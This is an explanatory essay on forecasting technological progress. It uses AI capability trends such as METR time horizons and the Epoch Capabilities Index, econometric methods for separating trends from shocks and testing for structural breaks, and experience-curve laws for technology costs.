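# Telling the long-run drivers of technological progress from short-term events

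## What trends, drivers and shocks are

Many technologies improve at a fairly steady rate for decades, but news about them arrives as separate events, such as a product launch, a discovery or a fall in share prices. Judging where a technology is heading requires finding out what causes the steady improvement, and whether a given event changed it or only drew attention to it. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the other.

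A case from artificial intelligence (AI) shows how easily long-run trends and short-term events get mixed up. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, launched GPT-5 and called it "a significant leap in intelligence" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). By then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a record of the best models' time horizons going back to 2019. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time of this horizon at about seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released in late February 2025, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. Five and a half more months at the old rate would give roughly 86 minutes. GPT-5's time horizon was about 137 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion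 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

That is 1.6 times the extrapolated figure, which is within the error bars. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, put these at about a factor of two in each direction, and only a bit less when comparing two models. Two weeks after the launch, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps. METR (2026), announcing an updated set of tasks, described the rate over the whole of 2025 as consistent with the historical trend.

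A *trend* is the average rate of change of a measure over a long period, usually a constant percentage a year. A *driver* is an input or process whose change causes the trend, so the trend would slow if that change stopped. A *shock* is a movement away from the trend. Big events and shocks do not always coincide. For example, the launch of GPT-5 was a very big event but, on METR's measure, a modest shock at most.

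Whether an event counts as a shock also depends on the measure. Technology shares fell sharply in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. This was certainly a shock to share prices, but less clearly one to the cost of AI, which was already falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) had been falling five- to tenfold a year.

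### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows fivefold every year: 5, 25, 125, 625. On an ordinary chart the last year's step takes up four-fifths of the height and the early years look flat. The same would be true wherever the chart stopped, so steady growth of this kind always seems to have taken off just recently. A logarithmic scale avoids the problem by giving equal height to equal ratios. If a quantity *x* grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years

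log *x*(*t*) = log *x*(0) + *t* · log *g*,

which is a straight line with slope log *g*. A real change of pace then appears as a bend.

If a quantity grows by a factor of *g* each year, its doubling time in months is 12 · ln 2 / ln *g*. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the computation used to train the leading language models grows 5× a year, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. Conversely, a doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3× a year (2^(12/7)). METR's latest estimate is a much shorter doubling time, about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

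| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3× | 7 months | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* |
| Training computation of leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Time horizon, estimate of November 2026 | 10× | 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues |

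Comparing speeds by their yearly growth factors can mislead. Going from 3.3× to 10× a year triples the factor but only doubles the slope on a logarithmic chart, as *METR Time Horizons* points out about an earlier update of the same series. Comparing doubling times or slopes is safer.

### What an event can do to a trend

Suppose a measure gains 10 points a year, and one day a new model lands 5 points above the trend line. The lead may fade, leaving the best model back on the line a year later, perhaps because the company had only done planned work early. Or the lead may last without growing, with progress continuing at 10 points a year from the higher starting point. This is a *level shift*, and here it puts progress permanently six months ahead. Or progress may continue at 15 points a year, which is a *slope change*. The lead is then 10 points after one year and 55 after ten.

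All of these look the same on the day a model launches, and forecasters can tell them apart only by looking at later models. A long-range forecast depends almost entirely on which one occurred. Statisticians use the term *structural break* for a date when a series has a lasting change in level or slope.

A shock's effect may never fade, because the measure may have no fixed trend line to return to. In a *random walk with drift*, a series moves each period by a constant average step plus a random step whose effect is permanent. Every surprise is then a small level shift, so a forecaster should start from the latest value rather than the old trend line.

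### The usual drivers of AI progress

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard puts its growth for leading language models at roughly 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. An older edition gave 4–5× a year for 2010 to May 2024, so the rate has been fairly stable for a long time. Training compute equals spending multiplied by *price-performance*, the computing power that a dollar buys. If a company triples its budget and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, its training compute grows 4.5-fold. The distinction matters for forecasts because spending and price-performance can change independently. For example, investors can lose patience while chips keep improving.

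The quantity and quality of data are another driver. Developers have moved from raw web text towards heavily processed text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Other AI models wrote some of this text.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the factor by which better methods cut the training compute needed for a given result. Multiplying training compute by this factor gives *effective compute*. If new methods reach the old result with a third of the operations, a company with an unchanged budget can train as if it had three times the compute. In practice it is hard to separate methods from data, and many published estimates lump the two together. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anson Ho argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. His best guess for the combined effect of methods and data is around 10× a year, with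 an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

### Three yardsticks

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on its own unpublished code, and its figures have since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.8 to about 45%.

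OpenAI's chief scientist supports this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor, so progress in prediction is the thing to follow. Loss is also unusually predictable. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data or training compute. A common form is *L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^*a*, where *C* is training compute and *E*, *A* and *a* are fitted constants. *E* is a floor, and each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap above it by the same fraction, which is about 11% if *a* = 0.05. In the conversation recorded in the notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff treat this predictability as a defining feature of their GPT models. A scaling law is more useful than a line drawn through dates because it ties loss to a driver, so you could use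 it to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing.

But loss doesn't measure the effect of anything that happens after pretraining. In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This stage teaches skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The effect can be very large. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

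The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks to place models on a single scale. Epoch AI borrows the method from educational testing, which uses it to compare students who sat different exams. A model with capability *C* has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, the expected score is 25% for a model at 140 on the index and 72% for a model at 150.

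The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the leading model in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 166. Steady progress appears as a constant number of points a year, recently 14, so the index needs no logarithmic axis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that scores rose in a straight line over time. The method uses neither dates nor compute, so the straight line does not come from assuming a link to either. The index shares the faults of the benchmarks it uses, mainly that developers can train models to do well on them.

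To measure an AI model's time horizon, METR times professionals on each task, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The result describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the result does not carry over to every kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

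The ECI and the time horizon can be roughly converted into each other. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year that would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, between METR's old estimate and its new one. I would not lean on this too hard, though, because

 the exchange rate may have drifted since the launch.

### Why a trend is not a driver

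A straight line on a chart describes what happened but doesn't explain it. AI models improve because of work by people and machines, and the trend can continue even when they switch from one method to another.

GPT-5 is again a good example. It landed close to METR's trend, yet it used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model, as an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains. The loss figures tell a similar story over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a span of nearly three years, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before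 they answer. Someone who predicted in 2023 that time horizons would keep doubling because pretraining would keep improving would have been right about the line and wrong about the cause. (Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period, which may distort the comparison somewhat.)

Then the causes seem to have changed again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If that lasts, it is a slope change in one of the inputs to AI progress. Overall capability need not speed up sevenfold, because pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models with equal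 pretraining loss. Their ECI scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

A trend line for the best models can also hide which company is advancing. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, and that each led the industry in turn. If so, two accelerations in the combined record could have a single cause that affected the two companies at different times.

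A chart of progress against time cannot by itself show what drives the trend, because compute and data have grown at the same time as methods have improved. When the pace picked up in 2024, Epoch AI counted several changes in training and use within the same few months. To separate the effects of these drivers, researchers need cases where only one changed, or experiments that hold the others constant.

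A real change in the trend's slope may take many months to detect, because only a few leading models come out each year and the estimate for each has wide error bars.

How far the trend can be extended depends on the answers to both. One way to find out is to run a *hindcast*, in which researchers give a forecasting method only the data up to some past date and score its predictions against what came after. Another is to check whether the drivers can continue. Training compute has grown 5× a year and the computing power of new AI chips 2.5×. If both rates held and training runs did not get longer, the share of new chips needed for the largest runs would double every year until it reached 100%.

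## Statistical models that separate trend from shock

A forecaster who has just seen a surprising result needs to know how much of the surprise will last. The two simplest statistical models of progress imply opposite answers. Economists worked out most of the theory while studying US output, because they had long records of it and wanted to know whether recessions do lasting damage.

### Fixed trends and random walks

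Let *y*(*t*) be a measure of progress in year *t*, on a scale where steady progress is a straight line. In the fixed-trend model,

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *g* · *t* + *c*(*t*), where *c*(*t*) = *ρ* · *c*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*).

The line *a* + *g* · *t* rises by *g* every year for ever. The deviation from the line is *c*(*t*), the year's unpredictable shock is *e*(*t*), and *ρ*, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the share of a deviation that survives into the next year. A random walk with drift has no such line:

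*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *g* + *e*(*t*).

The measure in the earlier example gains 10 points a year and one day lands 5 points above its trend line. If the trend is fixed and *ρ* = 0.5, the forecast is 2.5 points above that line for next year and only 0.6 points above it for three years ahead. If the measure follows a random walk, the forecast stays 5 points above the line for all future years.

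Forecast errors also grow differently under these models. Shocks to a random walk accumulate, and the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon, so a four-year forecast is typically off by twice as much as a one-year forecast. (Farmer and Lafond's error formula for technology costs also includes the error in estimating *g*.) With a fixed trend, the error soon levels off. If *ρ* = 0.5, it never gets more than about 15% larger than the one-year error. Someone who wrongly assumes a fixed trend will therefore be far too confident in long-range forecasts.

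In *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, Stock and Watson (1988) extended 1950s growth in US output per head in a straight line to 1987, then did the same with 1960s growth. The two forecasts were not close to each other or to actual output, and the error bands around them were not useful.

Either model is plausible for a technology. A rushed launch may give only a temporary lead, but people rarely forget an invention, which suggests that its effect should last.

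Fitting a trend line before measuring how fast deviations fade biases the result toward finding that shocks are temporary, because a fitted line always runs through the middle of the data. *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?* (Campbell and Mankiw, 1987) cites a simulation of random walks with 100 observations each. The true *ρ*, the share of a shock that remains after one period, was 1, but the median estimate after removing a trend line was 0.91. With quarterly data, a researcher who believed this estimate would conclude that 2% of a shock survives after ten years (0.91^40), when all of it does.

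### The dispute over US economic records

A time series has a *unit root* if the coefficient on last year's value is exactly 1, and part of each shock to such a series is normally permanent. A random walk is the simplest case. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconmic time series*, tested 14 long annual US series, including output, wages and prices, and could not reject a unit root in any of them except unemployment. This cast doubt on the usual view that output grows along a stable path and recessions are temporary dips below it.

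But failing to reject a unit root is weak evidence that there is one. Campbell and Mankiw instead estimated how much a forecaster should raise the forecast for ten years' time if output is 1% higher than expected this quarter. In most of the models they fitted to US data for 1947–85, the answer was between 1.3% and 1.9%, so the effect of the surprise grew over time. In the models that best fitted annual data going back to 1869, only about 0.15% remained in the long run. The difference came mostly from the years before 1929, for which the quality of the data is in dispute.

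In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) argued that a few big events had misled researchers. Suppose a series follows one straight line until 1973 and a flatter one afterwards, with only brief deviations from either. If a researcher fits a single line through the whole record, the series will stay on one side of it for decades at a time, which looks like a random walk. Perron proved that standard tests cannot reject a unit root in this case, however long the record. When he allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash in Nelson and Plosser's series, and for a change of slope after 1973 in postwar output, he could reject a unit root in most of the series. On this reading, nearly all shocks fade, and the exceptions are the crash and the oil price shock.

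Papell and Prodan think Perron did not show that the trend is stable, because a trend that has shifted permanently is not stable. They allowed two breaks only if these cancelled out, so that the series had to return to its original path. With this restriction they could reject a unit root in 6 of 13 series. I find this test more useful for forecasting than Perron's. His model describes the past well but can't be used to predict when the next shock like 1929 will come, so a forecaster who uses it still has to allow for permanent shocks.

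The data may be unable to settle the question. *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series* (Rudebusch, 1992) found that the competing models imply very different things about how long shocks last, but that the standard tests have little power to tell which model is right. The basic reason, according to Cochrane and Sbordone, is that the data contain few non-overlapping "long runs". A century of data contains only ten separate decades, and METR's record of AI time horizons, which begins in 2019, does not yet cover a full decade.

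### Splitting a series into permanent and temporary parts

In most real series, part of each shock probably lasts and the rest fades. In *A New Approach to Decomposition of Economic Time Series*, Beveridge and Nelson (1981) proposed a way to separate the two. They define the permanent part of a series today as its forecast for the very distant future, minus the drift it will accumulate by then, and the temporary part as the rest of its current value.

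Stock and Watson's simplest model of US output shows how this works. They estimated quarterly growth as

growth(*t*) = 0.8% + *e*(*t*) + 0.3 · *e*(*t* − 1).

Suppose output comes in 1% above forecast, so *e*(*t*) is 1%. The growth forecast for next quarter rises from 0.8% to 1.1%, and the forecast for later quarters stays at 0.8%. Output is therefore expected to end up 1.3% higher than previously forecast, so the permanent part immediately rises by an extra 1.3%. Output itself has risen by only an extra 1%, so the temporary part is −0.3%, which disappears next quarter.

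Beveridge and Nelson's method needs only past data, so it can be used in real time. But its estimated trend can vary more than the series itself. In one of their examples, half of any unusual growth carries over into the next period, which makes shocks to the permanent part twice as large as shocks to the data. This makes sense when growth has momentum, because an unusually good quarter also raises the forecast of later growth.

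More seriously, the split depends on an assumption that nobody can check from a single series. Beveridge and Nelson's method assumes that one shock moves both the trend and the temporary part. If you assume instead that permanent and temporary shocks are unrelated, a 1% surprise in US output raises the long-run forecast by 0.6%. Stock and Watson compared six models of the same data and got estimates of that increase from 0.6% to 1.6%.

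Many economists skip the modelling and draw a smooth curve through the data. The usual tool is the *Hodrick–Prescott filter*, which chooses trend values *g*(*t*) to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ [*y*(*t*) − *g*(*t*)]² + *λ* · Σ [(*g*(*t*) − *g*(*t* − 1)) − (*g*(*t* − 1) − *g*(*t* − 2))]².

The first sum penalises differences between the trend and the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. If *λ* is 0, the trend is just the data, and if *λ* is very large, the trend is almost a straight line. Almost everyone uses *λ* = 1600 for quarterly data. Hodrick and Prescott chose this value by assuming that a large temporary movement is about 5% in a quarter and a large change in trend growth is about one-eighth of a percent. The ratio of these is 40, and *λ* is its square, 1600.

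In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, Hamilton (2016) estimated the ratio from the data for several common series and got values near 1 or below. He also ran share prices and consumer spending through the filter. Past changes in either series are of little help in predicting its future changes, but the filter introduced patterns that made the resulting "cycles" highly predictable from their own past and from each other.

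The filter is also least reliable at the end of a series. With data up to 2016, it shows a flat trend in share prices through the 2000s and treats the crash of 2008 as a temporary dip. When Hamilton ran it on only the data available at each date, the trend fell during the crash, because the data in early 2009 did not yet include the recovery. Anyone who smooths a chart of AI progress to see whether the past year was unusual will have the same problem.

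Hamilton's replacement is a plain regression that predicts the value eight quarters ahead from the four latest values and counts the forecast error as the cyclical part. Moura (2022), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, replies that this method has much the same faults, because it also creates patterns of its own, its choice of eight quarters is arbitrary too, and its trend lags behind the data.

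### Identifying technology shocks by their long-run effects

None of these methods can show what caused a shock. One way to investigate causes is to study two series together and use an assumption from economic theory, as Blanchard and Quah (1988) did with US output and unemployment in *The Dynamic Effects of Aggregate Demand and Supply Disturbances*.

Start by predicting both series from their own past. Each quarter leaves two forecast errors. Suppose that two unrelated underlying shocks, *s* and *d*, each with a variance of 1, produce them:

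error in output growth = *b*₁ · *s* + *b*₂ · *d*

error in unemployment = *b*₃ · *s* + *b*₄ · *d*

The four *b*s are unknown, but the variances of the two errors and their covariance give only three equations, so infinitely many sets of values fit equally well. Blanchard and Quah added a fourth equation by assuming that *d* has no long-run effect on the level of output, which means that its effects on growth sum to zero over all quarters. This determines the *b*s, except for their signs. They interpret *s* as a supply shock, such as a change in productivity, and *d* as a demand shock, such as a burst of consumer spending.

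The method showed clearly how the effects of each shock unfold over time, but it did not establish how much each shock contributed to changes in output. Depending on the assumptions made about trends in the data, demand shocks accounted for anywhere from 40% to over 95% of the unpredicted movement in output a year ahead.

Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, applied the idea to technology. He used data on labour productivity (output per hour) and hours worked, and assumed that only technology shocks can change productivity permanently. If that is right, researchers can detect technology shocks without measuring technology directly. Galí found that hours worked fall after a positive technology shock and stay lower for some time. Most of his results held in the majority of the G7 countries. They are hard to reconcile with real business cycle theory, in which improvements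 in technology cause economic booms. Francis and Ramey (2005) re-examined the evidence in *Is the technology-driven real business cycle hypothesis dead?*

The assumption is the weak point, because other things may also change productivity permanently. A demand shock could do so by causing prolonged unemployment. The economist James Tobin, whom Stock and Watson quote, argued in 1980 that a decade of high unemployment would deprive a generation of young workers of experience and do damage that no later policy could fully repair.

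The same could happen in the other direction with AI. If investors become enthusiastic for reasons unrelated to any discovery, their money pays for research whose results remain after the enthusiasm fades. Galí's method would count this as a technology shock. The effect would be permanent, but the driver would be investor enthusiasm, so the classification would mislead a forecaster who wanted to know what happens when investment dries up.

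Slow movements in the data also distort the results. Over the postwar decades, US productivity growth and hours worked were both high, then low, then high again. Unless researchers allow for breaks in the productivity trend, this shared pattern makes better technology appear to raise hours.

Technological change may also affect the economy before it raises productivity. *Stock Prices, News and Economic Fluctuations* (Beaudry and Portier, 2004) examines share prices together with total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. The paper separately identifies a shock that immediately moves share prices but not productivity, and the shock that drives productivity in the long run. The two turned out to be nearly the same, which Beaudry and Portier interpret as investors hearing about future technology early. Consumption, investment and hours worked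 then rise a few years before productivity does, and this one shock accounts for about half of business cycle fluctuations.

If a real change in technology can take years to show up in the measure of progress, a flat chart just after an announcement is poor evidence that nothing happened. Rising share prices don't prove a breakthrough, because investors can respond to news that turns out to be wrong.

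### Testing for a break

The classic test for a structural break is named after the economist Gregory Chow and requires a date fixed in advance. The researcher fits one model to the whole record, then separate models to the periods before and after the date, and compares the sums of squared errors (RSS). In the form used by *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026), the test statistic is

*F* = [(RSS_full − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / *k*] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (*n* − 2*k*)],

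where *n* is the number of observations and *k* the number of coefficients in each model. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better by more than luck would explain.

For example, the squared errors of 20 quarterly growth rates around a single average might add up to 20. Using separate averages for the first and last ten quarters might reduce the total to 15. With *k* = 1, *F* = 5 / (15/18) = 6.0. If growth had not really changed, an *F* this large would occur about one time in 40, so most researchers would report a significant break.

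That is fair only if they chose the date without looking at the data. Suppose instead that someone tried every date except those in the first and last 15% of the record and reported the best one. That makes about 14 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51%. They share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%. A fair threshold for the largest *F* in such a search is between 8 and 9 in large samples, compared with 4.4 for a single date in this example, so a value of 6.0 is no longer significant.

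Someone who notices a bend in a chart, looks up what happened around then and runs a Chow test at that date has searched the whole chart, just as if a computer had done the searching. Zivot and Andrews made this objection to Perron in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. He treated 1929 and 1973 as dates given from outside, though he knew what the data looked like. When Zivot and Andrews selected the date as part of the test and raised the threshold to match, the evidence against a unit root weakened for many of the series.

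Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, add that even when the test date is fixed in advance, a significant result may come from a change at some other time. For example, a Chow test for a break at the launch of GPT-5 could detect a change that happened six months earlier.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks at unknown dates. It first tests for any breaks, using the largest *F* over all allowed ways of dividing the record. If it finds any, it tests one break against two, then two against three, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit significantly. Boldea and Hall recommend a 1% significance level for each test in a search for up to five breaks, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. They also suggest calculating the critical values from simulated series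 that resemble the data but contain no break.

Even when a test detects a break, it usually gives only a range of dates for it. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, found strong evidence of a break in labour productivity in US durable-goods manufacturing, but could only place it between 1992 and 1996.

There may also be no date to find. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proved that if a series curves steadily upwards, a break test with enough data will always report a break, even though nothing happened on the day it picks out. His subject is global warming, where one group of researchers found no detectable acceleration in data up to 2023 and another, with one more year of data, found it with over 98% confidence. He tested for curvature directly, by adding a term such as *t*² or *t* · log *t* to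 the straight line and asking whether its coefficient was above zero. (Epoch AI has compared straight and bent trend lines for AI capabilities.)

Vera-Valdés also wanted to know when the acceleration first became detectable, so he repeated the test with 432 end dates, one for each month from 1990 to 2025, and raised the threshold to allow for the number of tests. With the *t* · log *t* term, the test first detected acceleration with data through mid-2023 in one temperature record, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a third. It has not yet detected acceleration in the other two. People who follow AI do something similar when they redraw the trend after every important release, but they usually don't raise the threshold, so sooner or later one of their charts will show an acceleration by chance.

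### How long it takes to tell a jump from a change of slope

Suppose progress has been running at 1 unit a year when some event occurs. It then either jumps by 0.5 units and continues at 1 unit a year, or speeds up to 2 units a year without jumping.

| Time since the event | Gain with a jump | Gain with a new slope | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
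| 1 year | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

At six months both paths have gained 1.0, twice the normal amount, so no measurement on that day, however precise, can distinguish them. Before then the path with the jump is ahead, and someone could mistake its larger early gain for a sign of faster progress from now on.

Noise increases the time needed to tell the paths apart. A forecaster who takes one measurement and picks the nearer path will be wrong 5% of the time when the paths are 3.3 standard deviations of the noise apart. The paths reach that distance 10 months after the event if the standard deviation is 0.1 units, 18 months after if it is 0.3, and 26 months after if it is 0.5.

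The middle figure is roughly right for AI time horizons. METR's error bars of about a factor of two in each direction imply a standard deviation of around half a doubling. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, half a doubling is about 0.3 years of progress.

Taking more measurements shortens the wait only modestly, because the early ones carry little information. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the forecaster gets a new, independent measurement every quarter, the wait falls from 26 months to 21.

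All this assumes that the noise is temporary. If progress is a random walk, shocks build up and can look like a change of slope. If each quarter brings a permanent shock with a standard deviation of 0.25, half that of the measurement noise just described, the forecaster has to wait 33 months even with perfect quarterly measurements. These waits are best cases, because they assume the forecaster knows the old rate, the date of the event and the only two possible outcomes.

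In the meantime, people still have to make forecasts. If the two paths are equally likely six months after the event, the average forecast for the two-year mark is a gain of 3.25. Neither path produces that gain, so giving both numbers, 2.5 and 4.0, with a probability for each is more informative.

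## Trend forecasts tested on the records of past technologies

The economists who argued over US output had one long record. Records of technology costs are much shorter, mostly 10 to 40 years, but there are dozens of them, so a researcher can apply the same forecasting rule to each and count how often it would have worked.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use *Moore's law* in a more general sense, for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

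*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) · e^(−*μt*).

Here *c*(*t*) is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit in year *t*, and *μ* is the rate of decline. *Wright's law* is older. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft production, and it puts experience in the place of time:

*c* = *B* · *x*^(−*w*),

where *x* is the number of units made so far and *B* and *w* are constants. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put *w* at 0.38 for solar panels, which means that each doubling cuts the price by 23%.

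The laws imply different drivers of progress. Under Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, whatever anyone does. People usually interpret Wright's law as learning by doing, in which case a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them. In the solar data, prices fell by 11% a year while cumulative production grew by 37% a year. If the growth of cumulative production halved on a logarithmic scale, Moore's law would still predict a price 70% lower after ten years, but Wright's law would predict a fall of only 45%.

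The laws usually give the same answer, though. If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that *x*(*t*) = *x*(0) · e^(*rt*), then Wright's law makes cost fall at a constant rate of *w* · *r* a year, which is Moore's law. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. For solar panels, *r* is 0.318, and 0.38 × 0.318 = 0.121, the same as the measured rate of cost decline.

### Six rules and 62 technologies

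Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first large contest between such rules. They collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they tested:

- Wright's law with a delay of one year
- Goddard's law, which uses annual production and so represents economies of scale
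- a rule by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen that combines annual and cumulative production
- a rule by Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative production.

The rules were tested by hindcasting, which meant starting from each past year in each technology's record and forecasting later costs using only the data up to that year. The error was the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. Nordhaus's rule fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on later data, as rules with too many adjustable parameters typically do, so it was dropped from the comparison.

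Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, and the rule by Sinclair and his co-authors did worse at long ones. But the differences were small, and the choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of rule. For all the rules, the square root of the error rose by about 0.025 for each year added to the forecast horizon, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate.

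The near tie is little evidence either way on whether experience causes costs to fall, because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Lafond and colleagues later compared the two laws on 51 technologies. Wright's law forecast only slightly better, even though it was given the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

They also showed that the laws are hard to separate because a cumulative total smooths out the ups and downs in annual output. Annual growth in geothermal electricity production, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.116 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.013 for cumulative production. When cumulative production grows that steadily, its effect is hard to distinguish from the effect of time. To separate the laws, researchers need a case where production changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost,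 as it did in the Second World War.

Growing production may not fully explain the falling costs that Wright's law describes. Falling prices also increase demand, so lower costs may be driving production. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Magee and others, who measured experience by annual patent output and found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where patent output did not grow exponentially.

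### How large the errors should be

A forecaster also needs to know how far off a trend forecast is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out the likely error for Moore's law and checked the result against 53 technologies.

They assumed that the logarithm of cost, *y*, follows a random walk with drift. On average, *y* falls by *μ* a year, and the yearly shocks have standard deviation *K*. To forecast, they take the average yearly change in *y* over the last *m* years and extend it for *τ* years from the latest value. Only the first and last costs affect this average, because the costs in between cancel out when the yearly changes are added.

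The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Each future year brings a new shock with variance *K*², so after *τ* years the shocks contribute *τK*². The estimated slope is also slightly wrong. Its variance is *K*²/*m*, and the error grows in proportion to the horizon, which contributes *τ*²*K*²/*m*. Adding these gives

error variance = *K*² · (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

With *K* = 0.2, ten years of data and a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.3, so the standard error is about 0.55. The scale is logarithmic, so the forecast is typically off by a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.7. A 95% range would extend nearly a factor of three each way.

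In this example, future shocks account for two-thirds of the variance. When the forecast extends ten years ahead, as long as the record itself, uncertainty about the slope accounts for half the variance, and its share grows beyond that. METR's record of AI time horizons covers about seven years. If those time horizons behaved like technology costs, uncertainty about the slope would account for most of the variance in any forecast past the early 2030s.

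The noise also varies greatly between technologies. The table uses estimates from Lafond and colleagues, and its last column applies the formula to a forecast five years ahead, based on ten years of data.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Typical forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 44% | factor of 1.9 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 38% | factor of 2.9 |
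| Solar panels | 11% | 23% | factor of 1.5 |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 5% | factor of 1.1 |
| Beer | 4% | 15% | factor of 1.1 |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 13% | factor of 1.2 |

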